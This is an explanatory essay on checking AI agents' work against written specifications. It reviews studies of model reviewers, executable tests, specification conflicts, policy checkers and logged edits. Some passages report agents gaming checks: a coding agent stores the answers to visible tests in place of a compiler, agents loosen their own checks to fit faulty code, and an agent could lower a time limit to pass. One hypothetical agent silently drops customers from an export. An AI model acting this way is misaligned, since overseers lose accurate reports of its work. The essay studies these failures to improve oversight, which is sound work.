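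The experiment is also an imperfect test of a specification checker. The reviewers had no list of criteria and had to look for anything that seemed wrong. The subagent came closest to checking against a specification, since it had the original request, but many planted errors were factual mistakes that the request wouldn't have helped it find. Separate sessions had planted the errors, so the same-session reviewer was not reviewing its own mistakes. This may be why Song found little benefit from a fresh session, while Khullar and colleagues found a clear one.

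### Why two fresh sessions can share a blind spot

A fresh session makes a reviewer independent of the conversation, but the model is still the same, with the same training and the same gaps in its knowledge. If one review misses an error with probability m, the value of a second review depends on how much the two have in common:

```
chance that both reviews miss it
   =  m * m    if their misses are independent
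   =  m        if they always miss the same errors
```

If each review misses 60% of errors (m = 0.6), two independent reviews would together miss 36%, but two reviews with identical blind spots would still miss 60%.

Zietsman's planted bugs show that fresh sessions of the same model can share a blind spot. One function estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between known values, although the bond market's convention is to interpolate their logarithms. Claude missed this in all five fresh sessions, each time raising an unrelated concern about sorting and declaring the method correct. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five sessions and confidently described the swapped values as the official rule. OpenAI's Codex also missed it five times, but Gemini caught it every time. A different model can therefore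 catch an error the first one misses, but all four tools in the experiment, including Amazon's, missed a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every session.

A written criterion would have given each of these reviewers the missing fact. Zietsman noticed this by accident in an earlier run, where the functions' descriptions mentioned the conventions, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the text. Executable scenarios caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman had written each scenario for a known bug, whereas someone writing a real specification has to think of the rule first.

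Song measured the overlap on a larger scale in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), using the same 150 planted errors. The study added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, for 900 sessions in total. No single review by another model was significantly better than a fresh Claude session. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had 24.0%. The benefit appeared in pairs:

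| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude, both in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The Claude session that came first in both pairs found 56 errors. A second Claude session found only 8 that the first had missed, about a quarter of its total. GPT-5.4 found 29 that the first had missed, nearly half of its 64. Across all the sessions, two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of the errors that either had found, while a Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37% to 46%.

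Some of the mixed pair's advantage comes from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. On the artifacts where both sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one. The Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of them. The mixed pair would have found about 96 errors if the two models had been statistically independent, but some errors are probably hard for any model.

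A different model also has its own blind spots. About 7% of the cross-model reviewers' false alarms were complaints that some feature or tool in the artifact didn't exist, presumably because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. The grader in Outcomes is independent of the conversation, but it runs the same model as the agent. A team that also wants independence from the model has to add a second checker from another company, and even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

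### Model checkers and executable tests

A script that compares names character by character has no training data, and persuasion can't change its result. Where such a script can measure what a criterion requires, it is usually a better checker than a model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026), which presents a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software, compared both kinds of checker with human judgments of 120 finished runs. Purpose-written programs agreed with the human judgments on 113 runs, and a model judge agreed on 95. Part of the gap arose because the programs could read the application's state directly, while the model judge worked from screenshots, which show only part of a long terminal output.

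Models also make mistakes about plain facts in code. In one trial in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), a model judge gave a perfect 10 for following the constraints, although an automatic check had found code that imported from a service it was supposed to stay separate from. In 11 of 90 trials, the judge gave 5 or less although the automatic check found no violations. The judge may have been right in some of these trials, because a script finds only the violations it was written to detect.

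In the most discouraging result, Cuadron and Gupta asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to accept or reject finished code without knowing who had written it. The models agreed with the hidden tests 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. In Khullar and colleagues' study, models separated good code from bad almost perfectly, so accuracy evidently depends a lot on which errors the code contains. Cuadron and Gupta's agents had run their own tests before submitting, so the remaining mistakes were probably harder to spot. Withholding the conversation removes one source of error, but it doesn't make the checker able to find a subtle bug by reading the code.

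Dividing the work into small questions may help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on individual rubric items and still found substantial noise. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments brought consistent but diminishing gains. Judging several items in one call was cheaper but less accurate, which supports judging the customer export's ten criteria separately, at up to ten times the number of calls.

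Tests can reject good work because it solves the problem in a way the test writer didn't expect, or because they check something nobody asked for, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) examines such mismatches as one reason its rubric scores differ from the benchmark's test results. When a test fails and a model checker approves, someone should read the criterion before concluding that either is wrong.

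A harness can run checks written as ordinary code before asking a model for a verdict. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) calls the code checks gates and the model a judge. The gates need no model calls, and a judge sees only work that has passed them. It gets one piece of work and the matching part of the specification, but never the transcript. In a pilot with a small model and five questions, the gates rejected work 24 times and the judges 3 times. Eight of the gates' rejections and one of the judges' led to a new answer that passed. The judge that reviewed plans rejected all five it saw because they couldn't guarantee what a search would return, and no revision could have met that objection.

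The pilot is too small to show how well judges work, and its judges ran on the same weak model as the agent. In informal runs with larger models, judges rejected some fluent answers because the evidence didn't support them, and no gate had caught those answers. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and writing a gate for any error it catches repeatedly. The gate for the one error their judge had caught, an answer containing only a placeholder, took three lines of code.

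## Where checking against a written specification fails

A checker can return the wrong verdict even if it starts with an empty context, works from the written specification and uses code for measurements. The specification may be incomplete or contradict itself, or the fact that decides the verdict may appear only in the conversation. Even if the specification is sound, the checks may be based on a misreading of it, and an agent can pass every check without building what the user wanted.

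### Contradictions and gaps in the file

Criteria 7 and 8 of the customer export conflict only when a customer has an email address in the name field, so an owner who rereads the file can easily miss the problem. A longer document has more pairs of rules that could conflict in situations nobody has thought of.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, built a tool called VERISPEC to find such pairs. They tried it on OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each rule has a precondition P, which states when it applies, and a postcondition Q, which states what the model must then do. Two rules of equal authority conflict if some situation s exists in which

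```
P1(s) and P2(s) both hold, and
no behaviour satisfies both Q1(s) and Q2(s)
```

and no exception, example or other guidance in the document settles the matter. In the customer export, s is the customer with an email address for a name.

VERISPEC splits the document into rules, 405 in this case. These form more than 80,000 pairs, but most pair unrelated rules, so the tool gathers related rules into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then examines each group five times. It may report a conflict only if it describes a concrete situation, explains why both rules apply there, and shows that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

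The tool reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. One arises when a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. Under one rule, the model should carry out such requests without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. The search cost $55.62, about $11 per confirmed conflict. The developers of the Model Spec responded positively and began internal discussions.

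Making the model justify each report in these three ways greatly reduced false alarms. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same groups and only asked for inconsistencies, it reported 221, of which three were real. When they gave it the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, none of them real. Most of the false reports described apparent conflicts that the text already resolved. VERISPEC's precision is still modest, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed.

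A task specification is much easier to check for clashes. The ten criteria of the customer export make only 45 pairs, which fit into one prompt, and the owner can review every reported clash before the agent starts. Asking for a situation where two criteria clash also gives the owner a specific question to answer, such as what should happen to the customer whose name is anna@example.com. Without such a question, a warning that criteria 7 and 8 may conflict is easy to dismiss.

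Gaps in a specification are harder to find than contradictions, because checking the text for consistency doesn't reveal what it omits. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a widely used validation suite of over 900 programs. It scored 83.3% on 299 further tests, and almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The original suite only checks that correct programs give correct results, so it doesn't require the compiler to reject incorrect ones.

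The definition of C does require it, so the information was available, yet a whole category of behaviour went unchecked. An easy precaution is to go through the criteria and ask what should happen when the input is wrong. The customer export, for instance, has no entry for a customer without a joining date. This won't find every omission, and the rest will come up as complaints that lead to new versions of the file.

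### Verdicts that depend on the conversation

The specification for the customer export requires the agent to stop and ask if the work needs a change to the database. A checker without the conversation can tell from the database that somebody changed it, but not whether the owner agreed, so it can't judge whether the change was allowed.

Such rules are common in customer service. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 requirements in a simulated airline's policy and found that 29 depend on the dialogue or earlier tool results. For example, the agent may book a flight only after the customer has explicitly confirmed it. Their checker therefore reads the message history, which the previous section advised against.

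PolicyGuard sits between the agent and the database. When the agent tries to change the database, the harness holds the call and gives the checker the pending call, the company's policy, a checklist that a model wrote from that policy, and the conversation. The checker marks each requirement as met or not met, then lets the call through or blocks it with a short message that names the missing step, such as asking whether the customer wants insurance. Calls that only read data skip the check.

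Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system in which ordinary code checks the pending call without access to the conversation. The scores are the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts. PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent.

| Agent's model | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
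| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused in every attempt at the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. ToolGuard lowered two of the three overall scores because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

More computation can't make up for the missing history. Let A be the pending call, H everything that came before it, and p(H,A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. If error is the squared difference between the checker's estimate and the truth, then the best possible checker that sees only A has an expected error of

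```
E[ p(H,A) * (1 - p(H,A)) ]  +  E[ Var( p(H,A) | A ) ]
```

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by not having it. Suppose a set of booking calls are identical, but half follow clear consent and half follow none. A checker with the history can be perfect, because p is always 1 or 0. Without the history, the best estimate any model can make is 0.5 for every call, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

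When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. With the dialogue, it succeeded in 26% of attempts. This result fits the theory, but the setup may have made it almost inevitable, because the policy requires explicit confirmation and a strict checker that can't see any will block the change.

The gains are also smaller outside the airline simulation. In the retail and telecom simulations, PolicyGuard completed only one more task out of 114 in each. Even the 12-point gains in the table amount to six tasks out of 50, and only the results pooled over all three models are statistically solid. The evidence is stronger that using an independent checker helped. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own pending calls with the same policy and checklist, its score rose by 4 points instead of 12.

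A checker that reads the chat is exposed to false claims made in it. In separate tests, users falsely claimed a supervisor's approval or a completed identity check, or the researchers planted a fake approval in the tool output. PolicyGuard's score on the 24 refusal tasks fell from a perfect 24 to between 21 and 23. That drop is too small to prove that the lies worked, and the agent without a checker scored only 16 to 18. PolicyGuard's basic prompt includes a sensible defence, an instruction to trust values that a tool has confirmed and not those that a user only claims.

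### A record of permissions without the arguments

Kang and colleagues' results don't contradict the case for withholding the conversation. Their checker needs the conversation as evidence of what the customer said and what the tools returned. The bias in the earlier experiments arose because the model saw the agent's work as its own or saw somebody's opinion about the verdict. Developers could try to build a harness that supplies the evidence without the opinions.

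For the customer export, such a record might contain three entries:

```
14:02  agent asked    "May I add an index to the customer table
                       on the test copy?"
14:05  owner replied  "Yes, but only on the test copy."
14:06  tool call      create index on test.customers(name)
```

The harness copies these entries from its own log, so the agent can't compose them. The record must include the question word for word, because a "yes", like the shop owner's earlier "Great", means nothing without it. The record leaves out the agent's explanation of why the index is a good idea and its assurance that everything went well.

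The agent still has some influence, since it can phrase a question misleadingly. Somebody also has to choose which entries count as permissions, and if a model chooses, it can drop an entry just as a summary can drop a rule. Kang and colleagues compared a checker that had the whole dialogue with one that had none, so they didn't measure how much of the benefit a record like this would keep.

A careless record of an agent's run could lead to many wrong or missing verdicts. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge recorded agent runs from four benchmarks, and then judge the same runs from condensed versions. Of the initially correct verdicts, 31.0% became wrong or disappeared when the condensed version presented several operations as one, 30.9% when it showed only the result of work that the agent had delegated, and 20.3% when a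 marker replaced the older part of the history.

How the verifier worked affected the kind of failure. These are the losses when several operations appeared as one:

| Verifier's procedure | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Cite the evidence, then judge | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Cite, judge, then audit the judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct verifiers failed to return a verdict least often, but they also returned the largest number of wrong verdicts. When checking against a specification, a missing verdict is usually better than a wrong one, because the harness can respond to it. A checker should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell from this evidence", and the harness should then supply the original log.

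Restoring the original record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled only 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli varied how much they restored. Restoring the order and names of the actions without their contents recovered 34% to 54% of the losses, while restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. So an entry such as "owner approved database change" would probably be a poor substitute for the three lines above.

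Asking the verifiers again with the same condensed evidence recovered 23% to 33% of the lost correct verdicts, so part of the reported loss comes from instability in the models and has little to do with missing evidence. Some verifiers were also weak even with the full record. Their balanced accuracy on one safety benchmark was mostly between 51% and 66%, so some of the correct verdicts that were later lost may have been lucky guesses.

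### Checks that misread the specification

Most teams will let an agent turn the written criteria into tests. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do this on 291 tasks from 13 real Python projects. Each task consists of one plain-language requirement, the project's code, and an implementation of the requirement. The agent writes checks and a range of situations to run them in.

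The researchers then ran the checks on versions of the code that the agent hadn't seen. One version violated the requirement, while the others satisfied it but differed from the original in ways the requirement doesn't specify. Good checks reject the version that violates the requirement and accept the others, as well as the original.

| Agent | Violation missed | Correct code rejected | Both handled correctly |
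|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33% | 27% | 45% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 26% | 15% | 63% |

Zhong and colleagues kept only violations that the project's own tests had missed, so the agents would probably catch more of the ordinary mistakes. The middle column has the opposite bias. The researchers tried a limited number of correct alternatives, so some checks that passed may be too strict in ways those alternatives didn't reveal.

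A check rejects correct code when it tests for something that isn't in the requirement. A check for the customer export might require rows to be sorted by customer number because the existing tool happens to sort them that way. The file doesn't specify that order, so an export sorted by name would fail even though it meets all ten criteria.

Agents seem to pick up such demands from the code in front of them. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers showed the agents the violating implementation and told them, as before, to follow the written requirement. The share of tasks handled correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 52% to 21%. The four agents' checks now rejected the correct original on 12% to 41% of the tasks.

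When their checks failed on the code they had been given, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always treated the checks as wrong and adjusted them, so they approved many violations. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the code as wrong. They detected almost as many violations as before, but kept more requirements that the specification doesn't contain.

Better test situations would have fixed only part of the problem. When Zhong and colleagues supplied situations known to expose the violations, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught about two thirds of the violations they had missed before. The checks from Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught only about a quarter, which means that the checks themselves were too weak.

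These results favour writing the checks before the code exists, as in test-driven development, or at least having them written by an agent that has only the specification. This is an inference, because every agent in the experiment saw an implementation. Using a different model to write the checks is also a good choice, because sessions of the same model share blind spots.

A team can also test its checks as SpecGuardBench does, by running them on a deliberately broken version and on a correct version built differently. For the customer export, the correct version could sort its rows by name. Having each check quote the specification sentence it enforces helps the team spot checks that demand something the specification doesn't require.

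Agents can write good tests when the task defines the right answer precisely. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent wrote tests for 41 programming-competition problems. Its tests reached 0.952 coverage on faulty solutions that had passed the official sample tests, compared with 0.809 for the best existing method. Plain-language feature descriptions rarely define the correct output as exactly as competition problems do.

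### Passing the checks without meeting the intent

Suppose now that every check is right. An agent that can see the checks and run them as often as it likes may still produce something that passes them and little else. (It could also get a criterion weakened, which is a matter for the record of edits.)

SpecBench, the source of the compiler case, measures this with 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for JSON files, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a held-out test would do all three in one query. The specification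 tells the agent that such combinations will occur. The measure is

```
gap  =  visible tests passed (%)  -  held-out tests passed (%)
```

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all passed almost all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished good programs from bad. The held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three methods the harness used to choose which draft to develop further. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had a gap.

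The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21) because some short programs have features that interact a great deal and some long ones are easy to divide up.

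Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, which is too strong. They found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. The usual problem was that the agent had built each feature separately, with no shared structure to connect them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. An agent could write that program without trying to exploit the tests. The held-out tests may also be harder. The gap shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the agent intended.

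In one of the rare deliberate cases, an agent that had to write a compiler instead wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. The program passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The harness kept the version that scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and delivered the stored answers.

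Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. Showing the agents tests that combine features had mixed results. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points, though with only 11 held-out tests, 9 points is a single test. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Showing agents more tests seems to help when they can meet a requirement but have overlooked it.

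Those models are no longer the newest, but more recent work shows the same pattern. *AgentSWE* (October 2026) had coding agents build other agents. Eleven of the runs that started from scratch scored at least 90 on the cases the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of the eleven had written the visible cases directly into the program. Most failures were easy to notice because the delivered agent crashed or ran out of time. Others were silent, such as a delivery that passed every validity check but left four of its five required categories empty.

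### Why held-out checks help, and how feedback wears them out

A held-out check works because the agent can't fit its output to a test it hasn't seen. The check doesn't need to add any requirements to the specification. For the customer export, each visible test could cover one criterion, while a held-out test uses a table that lists a deleted customer whose name includes a comma next to an active customer with the same name. The specification already determines the correct result, and a tool that actually implements the criteria will produce it.

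Held-out tests aren't always the best way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents small programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. A model that read the code detected unambiguous cases very well, and held-out tests added little. Hard-coded answers are easy to see in a short program. Held-out tests are more informative for SpecBench's large programs, where each part looks reasonable but the parts don't fit together, because the tests run the parts in unseen combinations.

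A held-out test loses value each time its result influences the work. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a program, each of which would pass 80% of all conceivable tests, and a team scores them on the same 100 held-out tests. By chance, a score will typically be about 4 points above or below 80%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score around 87%. Without cheating, a team that picks that version and reports its score will overstate its quality by about 7 points.

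*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) cites mathematical work on why a held-out test set loses its statistical guarantees once somebody optimises against it. How quickly the set becomes unreliable depends on how much each report of the results reveals. Ten reports that say only "passed" or "failed" can form at most 2^10, or 1,024, different sequences, so the hidden tests can influence the agent in at most that many ways. If each report instead names one failing test out of 100, there are 100^10 possible sequences, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros.

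*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that studies of reused benchmarks have found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts, and that results carry over to new data when the feedback contains little enough information.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repair fewer failures when they learn only that something failed. Even detailed feedback may not lead to a fix. In eight of ten *AgentSWE* runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro edited an existing agent, the feedback during development named a requirement that the finished product still violated on the held-out cases.

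A team can get both kinds of feedback by keeping two sets of tests, one visible to the agent and one held out. The agent can see detailed results from the visible set at any time. The team runs the held-out set only when it has to decide whether to accept the work. If the work fails and the agent needs to know why, the team moves the failing test into the visible set and writes a new held-out test to replace it.

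A person also needs to read the hidden tests. An agent can object when a test demands something the specification doesn't, but only if it can see the test. Going by SpecGuardBench's figures, a sizeable share of hidden tests written by agents would reject correct work.

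## Logged edits and changes that emerge in conversation

The owner of the customer export can settle the clash between criteria 7 and 8 only by changing the specification. The owner can record the change as an edit, or the change can emerge in conversation without anyone deciding on it. Both may produce the same code that day, but only the recorded edit lets the owner find out a month later who changed what, and why.

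### A logged edit, step by step

An edit begins with a proposal. While building the export, the agent finds that customer 5120 has "anna@example.com" as a name. It stops because criteria 7 and 8 conflict, and suggests leaving such names empty. The proposal contains the exact new wording and a reason the owner can check, for example by looking up the customer's number. A reason like "Improves robustness" would be too vague to check.

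The owner approves, rejects or rewrites the proposal. Approval creates version 2, and version 1 stays on record. The log entry could look like this:

```
Version 2 | replaces version 1 | 8 October 2026
-  7. Names match the source table character for character.
+  7. Names match the source table character for character.
+     If a name contains an email address, the field is empty.
Proposed by   the agent
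Reason        customer 5120 has "anna@example.com" as a name,
              so criteria 7 and 8 conflict
Approved by   the shop owner
```

The harness then rechecks the finished work against all ten criteria, including the unedited ones. The existing tool copies every name exactly, so under version 1 it failed only criterion 8. Under version 2 it also fails criterion 7, and its score falls from 9 to 8 although the code is the same. Scoring the work under both versions separates the effect of the edit from real drift. Unlike version 1, version 2 makes a score of ten possible.

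Finally, the agent has to learn about the change, preferably in a new session that loads version 2.

When several agents work on one project, two of them may propose incompatible changes at the same time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore recommends sending all changes through one owner or merge process, and having each new version name the one it replaces.

### A change that nobody decided on

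In another version, the agent makes the same discovery, skips customer 5120 and mentions, halfway through a long message, that it has "excluded one malformed record". The owner replies to another part of the message. The agent writes "malformed records are skipped" in its progress notes, and in the next session it applies that note to names containing digits, which removes eleven more customers from the file. Nobody decided to leave customers out, and no message marks the point where the goal changed.

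| | Logged edit | Emergent change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Has to wait for approval | Takes effect at once |
| Attribution | The entry names the proposer and the approver | Somebody has to reconstruct it from the chat, and it may have no single author |
| Reversal | Restore the old wording and recheck the work | First find all the code and notes that depend on the change |
| Finished work | A checker can apply the new version to it | There is no new text to apply |
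| Power over the goal | Belongs to whoever may approve edits | Shared by everyone whose words reach the agent |

A check against version 1 would still catch the twelve missing customers, because criterion 3 requires every customer who isn't marked as deleted. But the owner couldn't tell from the result whether somebody had wanted them left out.

Reversing a logged edit also has limits. Restoring the old wording takes seconds, but rebuilding the code may take days, and neither retrieves a file that the accountant has already received.

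When changes emerge in conversation, unlikely people can influence the goal. The former developer who wrote the comment about nightly jobs in the shop's code could do so years later, just because the agent read the comment. Logging edits shifts that influence to the approver, which also has a drawback. If only the owner can approve edits, the accountant, who uses the file, has to persuade the owner before anything changes.

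### Who may write to the file

An agent that can edit its own criteria can pass a check by lowering them. Suppose criterion 10 limits the export to one minute, but the export takes three. The agent can satisfy the criterion by spending hours making the export faster, or by changing "one minute" to "five minutes" and giving the reason "realistic for large tables". The log would record the edit's author, time and stated reason, but this helps only if somebody reads the entry before accepting the work.

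SpecGuardBench offers indirect evidence that agents are inclined to do this, since two of its four agents nearly always adjusted their own checks to fit faulty code. Agents may be more careful with criteria that a person wrote.

Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the rejected action possible, from an effective gate, which prevents the action. A log alone is advisory. To create a gate, the owner has to store the specification where the agent's account has no write permission, and the harness has to load only approved versions from there. The agent can still propose edits. An instruction not to edit, like the one that protects Anthropic's feature lists, works only if the agent obeys it.

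The approval also has to come from outside the chat. Otherwise somebody could forge it, as Chen's tests showed.

Requiring the owner's approval is useless if the owner approves every edit without reading it. The harness can help by checking the current output against both the old and the proposed version of the specification. It should flag any edit that removes a criterion or, like the five-minute limit, turns a failed criterion into a passed one without any change to the code. A flagged edit may still be sensible. The edit for customer 5120 doesn't need a flag, because it makes the existing tool fail one more criterion.

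### SpecPath: the same requirements by different routes

An approved change can reach the agent as a correction added to the old specification or as a rewritten specification with only the current requirements. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way requirements reach an agent affects the result. They varied only the message history, keeping the code repository, final requirements, checker, agent configuration and budget fixed.

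The five tasks come from public pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers review. One concerns software that looks up stored secrets such as passwords. The program must raise an error if a required secret is missing and return a default value if an optional one is missing. The direct history states both rules once. Another history first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it with the same two rules.

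The agents saw the complete history before they started, and every run began with a fresh copy of the code, so no agent had to deal with code it had written for an outdated requirement. Wu and colleagues revised four histories that repeated requirements, because repeating only some of them could suggest that the others no longer applied. A project manager's reminder that lists three of ten criteria can cause the same confusion. After the revisions, two reviewers independently worked out the final requirements from each of the 25 histories and reached the intended answer every time.

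The researchers validated each checker by confirming that it accepted a reference solution and rejected both the untouched code and solutions that broke a single requirement.

Seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4-Mini, each ran in two harnesses, making 14 agents. None of the models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent had 20 minutes per run and attempted every version of every task three times. Of the 1,470 planned runs, 276 produced no valid result, mostly because of incomplete records or failures at the model providers.

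| History | What the agent reads | Average success | Failures where the direct version had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The final requirements, once | 78.8% | |
| Duplicate | The final requirements, twice | 75.8% | 19 of 100 |
| Split | The final requirements in stages | 77.7% | 11 of 100 |
| Override | An old rule, then its replacement | 81.1% | 8 of 100 |
| Cancellation | A temporary rule, later withdrawn | 80.3% | 13 of 100 |

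On average, the history made almost no difference. The researchers then grouped runs that shared the same task, agent and repetition. The agent succeeded with the direct version in 100 complete groups, but in 35 of these it failed with at least one of the other four versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that success with the direct version doesn't guarantee success with an equivalent history.

The conclusion is reasonable, but chance could explain the number. Suppose an agent solves a task in 90% of its runs, whatever the wording. The probability that it fails at least one of four further runs is

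```
1 - 0.9^4  =  0.34
```

which is very close to 35 in 100. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs vary randomly and that their control conditions don't provide a baseline for this measure. A suitable baseline would give the agent the direct version five times and count the failures in the same way.

The duplicate history had the most failures even though it contains no revision, and the override history had the highest average success. These results also don't fit the idea that revisions confuse agents. In the control conditions, rewording the direct version lowered success by 3.1 percentage points and adding neutral messages lowered it by 4.0, but both differences are compatible with no effect.

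None of SpecPath's conditions gave the agent a history of revisions followed by a consolidated restatement. Wu and colleagues only propose such a recap for future work, along with a ledger that marks each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled. The closest condition they tested, the direct version, is consolidated from the start and did no better on average than the revised histories. SpecPath therefore gives weak support for rewriting the whole specification, at least when the history is short and no code exists yet. The need for one current text is clearer for the checker, because a checker given an old file and a list of corrections must first work out which criteria still apply.

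### Changes that contradict earlier work

In an ongoing project, agents have to change code that follows old requirements. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, in which the agent keeps the same files and session. Each round's request adds to, corrects or contradicts the earlier requirements. After each round, tests check every requirement still in force, and tests for requirements that no longer hold are replaced. These requests resemble logged edits because each change is explicit and leads to a full recheck.

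In one task from *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, the agent writes a tool that runs the steps of a software build. In the first round, the user wants independent steps to continue when another step fails. In the fifth, the user wants the tool to start no further steps after a failure, mark the unstarted steps as "cancelled" and offer the old behaviour as an option. Everything else from the first four rounds has to keep working.

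Shen and colleagues tested 13 agents in two ways. In one, each round started from correct code written by the benchmark's engineers. In the other, the agent built on its own code, the run ended at the first failure, and a round counted as passed if any of four attempts reached and passed it. These are the three agents with the highest scores on their own code:

| Agent | Starting from correct code | Building on its own code |
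|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% |

The scoring causes part of this gap. If an agent has an independent 77% chance of passing each round, ending its runs at the first failure would lower its score on a nine-round task to about 70%, even when only the best of four attempts counts. The rest of the gap suggests that agents make later rounds harder for themselves, although a few very difficult early rounds would have a similar effect.

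Shen and colleagues also report that agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from correct code. But their count of failures grows from 886 in round 1 to 2,931 in round 7, so it apparently includes rounds that the agents never reached. The 57% is therefore poor evidence of how much an agent's own code contributes to its failures.

It also isn't clear that contradictions are harder than additions. In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of rounds with additions, 31.9% with corrections and 25.0% with contradictions. This comparison favours additions, because a first request rarely has anything to contradict. In rounds 4 to 6, all three rates were about 24%.

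The kinds of failure differ more clearly. In rounds with a contradiction, 14.9% of failures came from old behaviour that the agent had left in place, such as a data field that the new requirement had abolished. In rounds with a correction, 11.2% of failures came from breaking something that had worked, compared with 2.4% in rounds with an addition. In every kind of round, most failures were requirements that the agent hadn't met. An agent may not carry out even a well-documented edit, so the full recheck is essential.

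In four of the tasks, the requirements were in a project file, and a request might only mention that the file had changed. Agents averaged 50.1% on these tasks and about 21% on the others. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* presents this as a benefit for agents that kept a requirements document. However, the benchmark's designers supplied the documents, and the two averages come from different tasks. Shen and colleagues consider four tasks too few to show that the file caused the difference.

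### Restarting from a consolidated specification

Correcting an agent repeatedly often doesn't work. In FeatureLoop, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions.

According to Jarmak, by the time the user corrects a misunderstanding, it has already shaped the agent's plan, its choice of files and its unfinished code, and each further correction has to work against all of these. Jarmak therefore advises the user to stop adding corrections, write the current agreement into one coherent specification and start a new session from it.

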